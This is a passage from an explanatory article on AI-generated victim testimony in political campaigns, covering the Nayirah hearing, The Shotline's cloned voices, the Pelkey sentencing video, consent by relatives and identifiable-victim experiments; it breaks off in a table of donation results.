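# AI-Generated Victim Testimony in Political Persuasion

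## What AI-generated victim testimony is

AI-generated victim testimony, also called synthetic victim testimony, is a first-person account of harm whose words, voice or image come wholly or largely from an artificial intelligence system. Campaigns, advocacy groups and anonymous social media accounts can use it to argue for a law, attack an opponent or build support for a war. A language model can write the script, a voice model can read it aloud (in a particular person's voice, if recordings exist) and a video model can supply a face. A campaign can use any of these tools alone.

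Testimony here means a claim that people accept on the word of someone who was there. A listener who believes a witness trusts that the witness was present and is honest about what happened. Courts test both with oaths and cross-examination, but a thirty-second advertisement has neither.

Campaigns value testimony partly for that reason. Opponents can dispute a figure on violent crime by questioning how it was collected, but it is hard to dispute a mother's description of the night her son died without seeming cruel, and few viewers could check her story even if they wanted to. Her account also ties a general policy to a particular injury, and often to a culprit. This explains why consultants look for victims, but only experiments can settle whether victims change votes.

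AI-generated victim testimony presents an account as a victim's own when someone else composed it. If a campaign scripts a speech for a murdered teenager, the words come from a writer who did not witness the killing. If the teenager never existed, there is no witness for the audience to trust.

### Four forms and five questions

Reconstructed testimony attributes AI-generated words, voice or image to a real victim, living or dead, with or without permission. For example, The Shotline, a 2024 campaign, sent members of Congress AI recreations of the voices of people killed with guns.

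Invented testimony is an AI-generated account that its makers present as coming from a real victim, when no such person exists. A campaign might generate a shopkeeper who describes looters burning her store in a town where no store burned. University of Zurich researchers did something similar on Reddit, where their AI accounts posed as a survivor of sexual violence, among others.

A labelled dramatisation is also AI-made, but its makers tell the audience that no real person is making the statement. A charity might show an AI-generated girl describing a forced marriage and explain in a caption that she is fictional and that the script draws on several real cases.

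Assisted testimony is a real survivor's account that AI has edited, translated, voiced or anonymised. A torture survivor with family still in her home country might record a statement in Arabic, then use software to translate it into English and replace her face. If software generates most of the voice or image, the result counts as synthetic even though the story is hers.

Five questions separate these forms, and each can have a different answer from the others.

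| Form | Is the person real? | Did the events happen? | Are the words theirs? | Did they consent? | Is the audience told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed | Yes | Usually, though a script may add details | No, or only in part | Sometimes; the dead cannot | Sometimes |
| Invented | No | Not to this speaker | There is no such person | There is nobody to ask | No |
| Labelled dramatisation | No | Sometimes, to other people | No | Only the people behind the source cases could | Yes |
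| Assisted | Yes | Yes, if the survivor's account is true | Yes, after editing or translation | Normally | Varies |

An AI-generated scene can use words the person really said. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes an advertisement from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, that shows his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis at a desk. Talarico had made the remarks in the advertisement, but the scene never took place. A campaign could likewise take a sentence from a victim's old interview and generate a video of the victim weeping outside a courthouse while saying it.

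Whether a notice properly informs the audience depends on what it covers and when it appears. In the Paxton ad, a line about AI-generated video appears 20 seconds in. *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, notes that when a commercial ad imitates an ordinary customer talking into a phone, a disclaimer may reveal that AI made the performer and still leave viewers believing that a real customer had the experience. The problem is greater with victim testimony. "Made with AI" could refer to a retouched background or to an assault that never happened, so that label alone does not turn invented testimony into a labelled dramatisation.

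These forms can overlap. A reconstruction labeled as AI is still a reconstruction, because it attributes a statement to a particular person. Assisted testimony becomes more like reconstruction whenever the software adds something the survivor did not say. Audiences may also disapprove even when the speaker has consented. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 84 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate. People may be more accepting of software that protects a survivor.

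### A precedent from 1990

On October 10, 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl who gave her name only as Nayirah spoke to the Congressional Human Rights Caucus. She said she had volunteered at a Kuwaiti hospital and had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die on the floor.

Citizens for a Free Kuwait, which MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992) calls a front for Kuwait's ruling family, paid for the public relations campaign behind her appearance. The group hired Hill & Knowlton, where Lauri Fitz-Pegado ran the campaign. Focus groups had indicated to the firm that atrocities, above all the incubator story, were the most effective theme. Hill & Knowlton filmed the hearing and sent the footage to a distributor that served about 700 television stations. Two national networks aired parts of it that night to an estimated 35 to 53 million people.

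Seven senators cited Nayirah in speeches supporting the use of force, and President George H. W. Bush repeated her story at least ten times in the following weeks. In December, Amnesty International published a report that put the number of dead babies at 300, which seemed to give the story independent support. Bush cited the report in a letter to campus newspapers on January 9, 1991, according to Democracy Now!'s *A Debate on One of the Most Frequently Cited Justifications* (2003).

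Some people doubted the incubator account at the time. A piece in the Los Angeles Times (1991) asked on January 17 whether any hospital in Kuwait would own so many incubators, when a large public hospital in Los Angeles had 13. It also noted that the director of Middle East Watch, another human rights group, had not mentioned the babies in detailed testimony to Congress on Iraqi abuses.

The main facts came out after the war. In January 1992 the journalist John R. MacArthur revealed in the *New York Times* that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. Doctors at the hospital told a Middle East Watch investigator that the soldiers had not taken any incubators or removed babies from them. The Kuwaiti government hired Kroll Associates to investigate, and the firm conducted more than 250 interviews. Nayirah told Kroll she had never volunteered at the hospital, had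 stopped by for a few minutes, and had seen one baby outside an incubator for "no more than a moment." Amnesty withdrew its support for the story. ABC News had already found that premature babies did die in Kuwait, after many nurses and doctors fled.

Hill & Knowlton's chief executive denied that the firm had knowingly helped to produce false testimony. Tom Lantos, the congressman who co-chaired the caucus, said he had concealed the girl's identity at her father's request to protect her family and friends. He also argued that even a wholly fictitious story would not diminish the many real Iraqi abuses. Anyone who invents a victim to stand for real ones can make the same defence. But once the invention is exposed, people have a reason to doubt the real accounts too.

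Nobody can say how much effect the testimony had. The incubator rumour had circulated in the press and in Kuwaiti letters to the United Nations for more than a month before the hearing, and Nayirah's testimony added a witness. Lantos thought that without her the media would have picked something else.

Her case also shows how little the five questions depend on technology. The girl was real and, as far as anyone knows, willing. The events she described did not happen as she told them, accounts differ on how much the firm shaped her words, and the audience did not know who she was. Today a campaign could produce something similar without a girl or a hearing room, but it would still need television stations to air it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an analysis of AI use in the 2024 elections, repeats the argument that generative AI makes misleading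 material cheaper to create but not to distribute.

### How often campaigns use it

The cases on record from the first years of generative AI include a few victims. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, a study from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected 191 cases from media reports of January 2023 to March 2024 and sorted them by tactic and by goal. Three of their tactics cover most of what a maker of synthetic testimony would do:

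- Impersonation means assuming a real person's identity and acting on that person's behalf, as in the robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary.
- Appropriated likeness means using or altering a real person's features, typically in a still image.
- Sockpuppeting means creating a synthetic persona, such as a fake expert or activist, and making it act in the world.

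Reconstructed testimony falls under the first two headings, and invented testimony falls under sockpuppeting. The scheme distinguishes real people from synthetic ones but does not classify testimony by whether the events happened, and it has no category for victims.

Among the cases Marchal and colleagues studied, shaping public opinion was the most common goal, at about 27 percent. They place "digital resurrections," AI recreations of people who have died, under a much smaller goal called reach, meaning efforts to spread a message or a brand, which made up 3.6 percent. In February 2024, two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of school shooting victims to press Congress on gun violence. In August 2023, TikTok creators who said they wanted to raise awareness gave AI voices to dead or missing children, who narrated disturbing details of what had happened to them. Marchal and colleagues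 observe that such uses exploit the likeness of people who cannot consent, and that they do not necessarily break an AI model's content policies.

They also found politicians who cloned their own voices to address constituents in other languages, and objected to the lack of disclosure. Assisted testimony would use the same technique. Their whole collection comes from press coverage, so it would omit any invented victim whom no reporter caught.

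The best count of AI-generated ads in American campaigns comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. It identified less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 election cycle. The group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 ads worth about $20 million by May 2026, and a total of 164 ads worth just under $80 million by September 4. The group's next published total, in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), was $137 million. Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) reports that this total covers 220 ads through October 11, about three weeks before the midterms.

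The growth is steep, but the identified AI ads account for at most 1.4 percent of all campaign ad spending. Dale Leal reports that the tracking firm AdImpact estimated the total at more than $10 billion in October. The AI ads ran in 34 states. According to Greenwood, Republican advertisers sponsored 81 percent of them and Democratic advertisers 12 percent, and 27 percent carried a disclaimer about AI.

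Most of the AI-generated ads that reporters describe show political opponents. A Michigan ad showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Death to America." An Oklahoma ad showed a candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* on such ads, and Axios's *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) had described similar attack ads in June. Nearly half of all 220 ads contain AI versions of real politicians, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The rest could include generated crowds, landscapes or ordinary citizens.

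No public count of ads with AI-made victims appears to exist. Wesleyan breaks its list down by the sponsor's party and by disclaimer, but does not report who speaks in the ads. Its staff look for disclaimers, follow news reports and watch for AI visuals and deepfakes, a method that would also tend to miss victims. In *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the project's co-director Michael Franz says that they catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Maine candidate on the back, but "miss less obvious uses of AI." Viewers know what Obama looks like and can guess that he did not pose for the ad, but they have no real person to compare with a generated widow. When an actor reads a script written by a language model, the ad has no visible sign of AI. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that campaigns are not making such ads.

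### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers use experiments to measure the influence of ads, because counting ads doesn't show how much they influence people. They randomly assign people to see a message or to join a control group, which sees nothing or something unrelated, and then ask everyone the same questions. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so that difference comes from the message, apart from chance.

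For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually report the effect in percentage points. If 50 percent of the control group support a bill and 53 percent of those who saw the ad do, the effect is three points. The ad produced a net gain of three supporters for every hundred viewers, though some viewers may have moved the other way.

Many studies use rating scales instead, and the scales differ. Two standard measures make them comparable. The first, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread around the average. The second, r, is a correlation. In an experiment it measures how closely a person's answer goes with having seen the message, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. A negative value means that the message backfired. For two groups of equal size,

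d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of .05 is equivalent to a d of about 0.10, and an r of .19 to a d of about 0.39. Both values come up again in research on victims and stories.

If one person is drawn at random from each group and the message has no effect, the person who saw it will have the higher score 50 times in 100. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, this rises to about 53 times in 100 for r = .05 and about 61 for r = .19.

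Effect sizes (d) can be roughly converted to percentage points. Suppose the control group splits evenly on a bill, and everyone above the midpoint of the scale supports it. A d of 0.10 would then raise support from 50 to about 54 percent, and a d of 0.39 would raise it to about 65 percent. The gain is smaller when opinion is lopsided, because fewer people are near the midpoint. These effects are measured by questionnaire, often minutes after people see the message, and may not carry over to a vote weeks later.

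## How a real victim's voice is reconstructed, and who can consent

The Shotline is the clearest example of reconstructed testimony in a political campaign. Visitors to its website could pick a message in the AI-generated voice of a dead person and send it as a phone call to a member of Congress. Two American gun control groups launched the campaign on February 14, 2024, six years after a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. One group, March For Our Lives, grew out of that shooting. Manuel and Patricia Oliver founded the other, Change the Ref, after their 17-year-old son Joaquin died in it.

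### How The Shotline made its calls

The campaign began with six people. March For Our Lives' *Voices lost to gun violence return to call lawmakers with their stories*, the launch announcement, and KSL's *These 6 young people died by gun violence*, which carries a CNN report, describe how each of them died:

- Joaquin Oliver, 17, died in the Parkland shooting in 2018.
- Uziyah "Uzi" Garcia, 10, died in May 2022 when a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas.
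- Akilah Dasilva, 23, died in a mass shooting at a Waffle House restaurant in Tennessee in 2018.
- Jaycee Webster, 20, died in 2017 when a gunman shot him in his bedroom in Maryland.
- Ethan Song, 15, died in Connecticut in 2018, in an accident with a gun left unsecured at a friend's house.
- Mike Baughan, 30, of Maryland, killed himself in 2014 with a gun that had taken him 15 minutes to buy.

A voice-cloning model is trained on many speakers to learn how voices vary. It can then estimate what is distinctive about one person's voice from a short sample and read any typed text in a close imitation of it. In Muse by Clios' *This Powerhouse Gun-Safety Appeal Uses AI to Recreate Victims' Voices*, Tim Vaccarino of MullenLowe, the ad agency behind the campaign, says each voice needed only six seconds of audio, although the team used more for better quality. Northeastern University reports that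 the voice company ElevenLabs was a partner. Uzi's father, Brett Cross, told CNN that he spent hours searching old playground videos for usable speech, worked with the technicians on the pitch, and listened to the result repeatedly before approving it.

The AI generated only the sound of the voices. Vaccarino says the agency wrote the scripts with each family, down to the tone and rhythm the victim would have used in conversation. In Uzi's message, the voice gives his name, mentions video games and the family trampoline, and describes him as a fourth grader at Robb Elementary, "or at least I was" until a man with an AR-15 rifle killed 18 classmates, two teachers and him. Joaquin's message is angrier. The voice accuses lawmakers of never having cared, asks how many dead voices they need to hear, and ends by warning, "If you fail to act now, we'll find somebody who will."

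The organisers disclosed their use of AI, but the cloned voice itself delivers the disclosure. In the two full messages that March For Our Lives published, the voice speaks several sentences before explaining that the family used AI. In Glimpse from the Globe's *AI is Resurrecting School Shooting Victims in Calls to Congress*, a congressional intern who answered one of Uzi's calls writes that something seemed wrong with the young caller's voice, but the intern could not pinpoint it. Neither message mentions that an advertising agency helped to write the words. Ethan Song's message, which Northeastern University quotes, says his parents have recreated his voice so that he "can finally ask" for action, which implies that the request had been his all along.

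The site's counter passed 54,000 calls in about a week, according to KSL. Northeastern University reported more than 119,000 by March 2024, and the total reached 170,547 by October 28, according to the intern's essay. About 70 percent of the October total therefore went out within weeks of the launch, while the press was covering it.

These totals count what visitors sent, and none of the accounts reports a measured effect on legislators, such as a changed vote or a new sponsor for a bill. The intern writes that congressional staff take messages only from real constituents and ignore automated ones. If that holds beyond one office, most of the calls achieved little by themselves. MullenLowe chose the telephone because calls are among the most effective ways to get an elected official's attention, but that is a reason to have constituents make the calls themselves.

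The campaign could have tested whether the voices influenced lawmakers by directing calls to a random half of the offices and comparing what the two halves did afterwards. Instead, visitors chose which offices to call, so the offices with the most calls were probably those with the most gun control supporters among their voters. Nobody could then separate the effect of the voices from the effect of the voters. Vaccarino says the parents told him that changing one mind in Congress would make the campaign worth the effort.

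Experts who spoke to reporters were mostly favourable. In Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them. Now, their voices will lobby Congress*, an NPR report, Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the campaign an effective and "non-nefarious" use of generative AI because the organisers disclosed it and were not trying to deceive anyone. Rupal Patel, who researches synthetic voices at Northeastern, thought hearing a voice brought listeners closer to the story. On social media, critics called the campaign "ghoulish" and accused Cross of using his son as a pawn. One commenter objected to putting words in dead people's mouths, a complaint that disclosure does not resolve.

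### From a fixed message to an interview

The Olivers had recreated their son before. Michigan Public reports that in 2020 they worked on a video in which an AI version of Joaquin spoke about the importance of voting. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of him in public. In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, an ethical analysis of AI versions of the dead, Spitale and Germani (2025) write that his parents made this version as part of their gun control activism and at first used it privately, to hear their son's voice again.

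Cross could replay his son's recorded message until he was satisfied, but if a language model composes answers during a live interview, relatives can approve only the system, not each sentence, and they hear the answers when everyone else does. Spitale and Germani point out that such a system will inevitably produce things the real person never said. As possible safeguards, they mention limiting an avatar to the person's recorded words or giving the family a veto over its output. A live interview leaves no time for a veto, and recorded words would rarely fit the questions. Joaquin died in February 2018, at 17, and whatever he thought about guns then, he left no opinion on anything that happened in the seven years before Acosta interviewed his likeness.

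### Christopher Pelkey at his killer's sentencing

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, during a road rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At his sentencing before Judge Todd Lang on May 1, 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI version of Pelkey addressed the court. A family was again using a recreated voice to influence an official, though not as part of a campaign, and this time the judge explained his reaction on the record.

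Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words for the video. KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026) reports that her husband made it. Nearly 50 people also submitted written statements to the court and 10 spoke, according to Martinson (2025) in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she intended the video to sway the judge, and asked whether anyone leaves a film complaining that it was too powerful.

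Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, reports that the AI figure opened by explaining that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. It then told the court that the video was a true representation of who Pelkey had been. It forgave Horcasitas and, according to KVIA, said that in another life the two men "probably could have been friends."

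Judge Lang said, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and said it matched what he had heard that day about the victim's character. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the maximum available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years according to Bot Mutiny, or nine and a half according to Pereira (2025), in *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing*. The video clearly moved the judge, but its effect on the sentence is hard to determine, because the AI figure forgave the defendant and the judge gave him more time than prosecutors requested.

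At the time, some observers saw little risk. Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo who studies AI in legal cases, said in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) that the video's impact was more limited because the audience was a judge, not a jury, and because the family had not submitted it as evidence. The appeal court later disagreed. KVIA reports that Horcasitas's lawyer had no advance notice of the AI and did not object at the hearing, so the court could intervene only for a fundamental error.

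The defence argued that a lifelike recreation gave imagined statements undeserved authority. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family replied that the video clearly credited Pelkey's sister, Wales, and was no different from any other video at a sentencing. The state added that Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, which were consistent with a statement Pelkey himself had written and another relative had read in court.

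On September 30, 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. They compared the video with photographs from an earlier murder case that showed a police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to prejudicing the court, but they recorded a real event. The judges wrote that the Pelkey video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister" and erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought. They did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video.

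For political testimony, the most important part of the ruling is about disclosure. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the video presented the sister's statements as the victim's, and a notice that it was artificial did not change that. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges wrote. Lang knew he was watching AI, but he still spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness," as if Pelkey had forgiven someone.

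That is one judge's reaction, and the appeal court admitted that the record does not show exactly how the video figured in his reasoning. A criminal sentence must also meet standards of reliability and fairness that don't apply to campaign advertisements. Still, a trained judge who knew the words were invented treated them as information about the dead man, and voters or legislators could do the same.

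As of early October, the court had not set a date for the new hearing. Wales told Gault that she was prepared to read the script herself, unchanged, before the same judge. Everyone would then see that the words were hers.

### What relatives can authorise

No account of The Shotline or the Pelkey case mentions instructions from the victims, and few people who died between 2014 and 2022 could have foreseen their voices being used this way. Their relatives gave permission instead. Whether their permission is enough depends on which part of a message they approve.

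Some sentences in the Shotline scripts give biographical details, such as Uzi's love of the trampoline, which his family can vouch for better than anyone. Others describe the death, and police records or news reports can confirm most of those details. The scripts also contain reproaches and demands, and nobody can confirm that a 10-year-old held a view about Congress or that Joaquin would have threatened lawmakers with defeat. His parents may have good reasons to believe that he would have, but the sentence in his voice expresses their belief about him.

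Families have a strong claim to control the recordings, because close relatives usually knew the victim best and suffer most when strangers misuse a likeness. When fans in China made an unauthorised avatar of the late singer Qiao Renliang, his outraged parents said it "exposed scars." Spitale and Germani cite the researchers Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who want the person's explicit consent in life or, failing that, at least the permission of the next of kin. In *From Principles to Practices*, a collection of 11 case studies from the non-profit Partnership on AI, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) report that the video company D-ID obtained consent to "digitally resurrect" victims of domestic violence. Since those victims were dead, the permission presumably came from their families.

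The Shotline families could also point to their openness and to years of failure by other means. "We have tried almost every single way," Manuel Oliver told CNN, adding that the families had not been very successful. Cross said that they had to become more creative because Uzi was not there to speak for himself. These are sympathetic reasons for a parent to try this, but they do not give a parent authority over a child's opinions. If long failure did that, every frustrated movement could claim the same right. Oliver told people who found the calls disturbing that something is wrong with anyone more troubled by a recreated voice than by shot children. His reply is persuasive about priorities, but it does not establish that authority either.

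Critics argue that making dead people perform can wrong them by violating their dignity. Spitale and Germani give the example of a diary. Its writer might be content for relatives to read it, but not for an AI to turn it into new statements in their name. A loving parent's careful script is far from the worst case they discuss, in which users make an avatar say degrading things. But political demands need particular caution, because many people come to disagree with their parents about politics as adults, and a victim who died at 10 or 17 did not live to adulthood.

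If permission from relatives justifies recreating a victim's voice, it also has to do so for every cause. Suppose the parents of another child who died in a school shooting concluded that teachers should carry guns, and recreated the child's voice to ask for it. They would have the same claim as the Olivers. If a victim's parents disagreed, one could use the child's voice to demand a law and the other could use it to oppose that law. Anyone who accepts the Shotline calls because the families consented has to accept these messages too, and anyone who finds them absurd has a reason to doubt that consent made the Shotline calls acceptable.

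It is also unclear who counts as family. Irene Solaiman, who led global policy at the AI company Hugging Face, found the messages moving but told NPR that it is not settled which "loved ones" may control them. It is also not settled how control is divided between relatives, the developer and the people who distribute the audio. The Shotline checked identities and approvals when a family submitted a new victim, but such a check can confirm a parent's approval without showing whether a sibling or widow agreed.

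The campaign may also affect other bereaved families. Oliver told CNN that some parents were reluctant to take part, while more than two dozen others had sent in audio for possible future calls. No report describes pressure on anyone, but when a campaign presents recreating a child's voice as what a devoted parent would do, refusal becomes harder to explain. The scripts also affect families who have not consented. Joaquin's message promises that "other victims like me" will be calling, and relatives of the 16 other people who died at Parkland may not want their dead counted in that group.

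Spitale and Germani set out conditions for an acceptable AI version of a dead person, and The Shotline meets several of them. It disclosed the AI, the families supervised it, and its recordings were fixed, so they could not depart from the script. It does not meet the condition on the person's intent before death. Spitale and Germani also want consent from the people who engage with the recreation, which makes sense for a mourner choosing to talk to a chatbot. Congressional staff who answered the telephone did not choose to engage with a recreation, although citizens do not normally need lawmakers' consent to lobby them.

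Consent can also become outdated. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, argue that authority over a recreation has to remain traceable as it passes to relatives, companies and new audiences. They examined the public documents of 93 products that recreate or commemorate dead people and animals, or that could supply the technology. For 82 of them, information about consent or authority was thin, as was information about how to object. The sample includes pet memorials and ordinary online memorials, one person did most of the coding, and companies may have procedures they do not publish, so the figure does not measure how campaigns behave. Still, a mother who approved a campaign's script in 2024 may regret it in 2026, after strangers have sent it thousands of times. Shi and DiFranzo would let affected relatives ask for notice, review, correction or removal without giving each an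 equal veto.

Relatives can permit the use of a victim's voice and attest to how the victim lived, but they cannot make their own demand the victim's. They can make the demand in their own names and play real recordings of the victim, as the Arizona judges allowed. A family that still prefers a recreated voice could at least have it state who wrote the words. That would be more honest than the Shotline messages, though the Arizona ruling suggests that some listeners would still take the words as the victim's.

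### The comparison with an actor

Defenders of reconstructions often compare them to acting. Alex Quilici, who runs a company that blocks robocalls, reminded CNN that nobody minded old advertisements with the notice "celebrity voice impersonated." The comparison is strong because films and plays regularly put invented opinions into the mouths of dead people, often without asking a relative. If inventing a dead person's words were always wrong, most historical drama would be wrong too.

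The most developed version of the idea that a reconstructed voice is a performance comes from the debate about chatbots for mourners. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story, who liken such a chatbot to an improvising actor who has studied a character sketch of the dead person. The mourner joins in, as spectators do in participatory theatre, and helps create the fiction. On one version of this view, users should treat the avatar as a character actor giving a convincing portrayal, and something has gone wrong if they begin to treat it as the dead person.

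Political testimony lacks most of what makes that arrangement work. The mourner knew the dead person and can tell when the imitation is wrong, but a congressional aide who never met Joaquin has nothing to compare the voice with. The mourner also chooses to take part and mainly affects herself, while a political message asks an official to change the law for everybody. Theatre audiences know that a character's plea is addressed to other characters, but the Shotline used its voices to make a real request of congressional offices.

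A human performer also keeps the actor and the character visibly apart, because viewers see a different face, and usually a name in the credits, which reminds them that someone is interpreting. A clone removes that reminder, which is close to what the Arizona judges meant by interpretive distance. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that automatic emotional responses can persist against a person's conscious belief. They quote Christi Angel, who talked to an AI version of her dead partner and said that she knew it was an AI system but felt that she was talking to him. Angel was grieving, and a stranger might keep more distance, but Judge Lang, who was a stranger to Pelkey, called the forgiveness genuine.

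Campaigners who rely on the comparison could apply it to their own work by hiring an actor who does not resemble the victim to read the same script, under a caption stating that the parents wrote it. If they expect the actor to be nearly as persuasive, they don't need the clone. If they expect the actor to be much less persuasive, part of the clone's power comes from listeners treating the words as the victim's own. Some of the difference might come from the sound of a lost child's voice, as Patel suggests, but a home video can supply that without inventing anything.

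### Living victims

A campaign can ask a living victim for consent, so the arguments about next of kin do not apply. A competent adult decides what to say in public, and neither a spouse nor a charity that helped them can decide for them. If a survivor refuses to endorse a bill and a campaign generates the endorsement anyway, it has overridden that refusal. If the campaign never asked, it cannot justify guessing at the survivor's wishes, because it could have asked.

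Useful consent has to cover the finished product, so a survivor should agree separately to the interview, the cloned voice and each script. The survivor should hear the final version, know which campaign will use it and for how long, and be able to withdraw. Before the survivor agrees, the campaign should explain that withdrawing will not recall copies others have already shared. As was true long before AI, a survivor who depends on an organisation for housing or legal help may also find it hard to refuse a request from its staff.

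Two of Partnership on AI's cases concern living people who wanted protection. The BBC used AI to replace faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. A narrator explained the technique at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. The Canadian broadcaster CBC considered using AI to conceal a source's identity but decided against it, partly because it thought audiences did not yet understand such methods and partly because the software provider took too little responsibility for moderating content. Neither broadcaster was making political advertising. In both cases the people had chosen to speak, so the main remaining questions were how to inform viewers and whether to trust the supplier.

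The human rights group WITNESS, in the case it wrote for the collection, warned that even artistic projects meant to stir the conscience can do harm if they lack prior consent or don't make clear that they are synthetic. Consent is hardest to settle for children and missing people. A parent can usually consent for a young child, but the child may grow up to reject both the publicity and the politics, so a campaign has reason to wait or to leave out the child's identity. A missing person cannot be asked and may still be alive. Google's researchers collected incidents in which TikTok creators used AI voices for missing children to narrate what had happened to them, though those children might one day come home and dispute the account.

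## Whether one identified victim moves people more than numbers do

Campaigns recreate or invent victims because they expect one person's suffering to move an audience more than statistics would. In what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, people reportedly help one specific victim more readily than unnamed or statistical victims. Early experiments seemed to confirm the effect and charities built appeals around it, but larger tests have found little or no effect. Nearly all of these studies measured donations to charity, so even the positive results may not apply to voting.

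### Schelling's remark and the first experiments

The economist Thomas Schelling raised the idea that one identified victim moves people more than numbers do in a 1968 essay on how societies value lives. He wrote that a particular person's death evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion," and that most of this disappears when the death is a statistic. The usual illustration is Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) points out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

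Jessica's case cannot show why people gave, because she differed from a statistic in many ways. In 1997 Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein tested four possible reasons why specific victims move people more. These victims are more vivid, and their suffering is certain, not just probable. People judge their cases after the harm, when it is easier to assign blame. Finally, a specific victim is the whole group at risk. Only this last reason got strong support. A disease that kills all 100 people at risk troubles people much more than 100 deaths spread across a country.

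Small and Loewenstein suspected that people give more to a specific victim even when they know nothing personal about them. A name or photograph might have influenced donors by revealing the victim's age or sex, so the researchers varied only whether the victim had already been chosen. In a laboratory experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs in a draw. Those who kept their tokens could share them with a loser they knew only by a number. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave an average of $3.42, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

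The researchers then paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 each for a survey and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four needy families. One version said the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, without revealing which, and the other said it had not yet chosen. Gifts averaged $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 20.

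Small and Loewenstein thought emotion was the likely cause but did not claim to have shown it. When they gave the two letters to 42 other students, both groups reported about the same sympathy and sense of responsibility.

### One child or eight

Charity appeals usually show a single, named victim. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested the effects of number and identification separately. They told students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on an expensive drug. The sum needed was the same either way. Some students also received each child's name, age and picture, while the others received no identifying details.

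Identification helped mainly when there was one child, who then attracted considerably larger contributions. It did not raise gifts to the eight children in the same way, so identification alone does not explain the increase. Researchers call the advantage of one victim over several the singularity effect. Kogut and Ritov traced it to participants' distress, which was strongest for the single identified child. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that the effect may arise because people see an individual as a coherent whole and so form stronger impressions of one person than of a group.

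Kogut and Ritov found the same pattern with real money in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005). People who could choose to help one child, a group or both gave similar amounts to each, and on average they gave less than people who had seen only one appeal. Paul Slovic applied the idea to politics in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), which connects inaction over genocide with the way feeling fades as the number of victims grows, which he calls psychic numbing.

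### Rokia

The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey and gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Each person sealed a gift, or nothing, in an envelope. Some letters contained statistics, such as the three million children in Malawi affected by food shortages. Others had a picture and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger.

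| What people read | Average gift, 121 people | Average gift, 159 people |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.14 |
| Rokia's picture and story | $2.83 | $2.38 |
| Statistics, after a lesson on the effect | $1.26 | Not tested |
| Rokia, after a lesson on the effect | $1.36 | Not tested |
| Rokia and the statistics together | Not tested | $1.43 |

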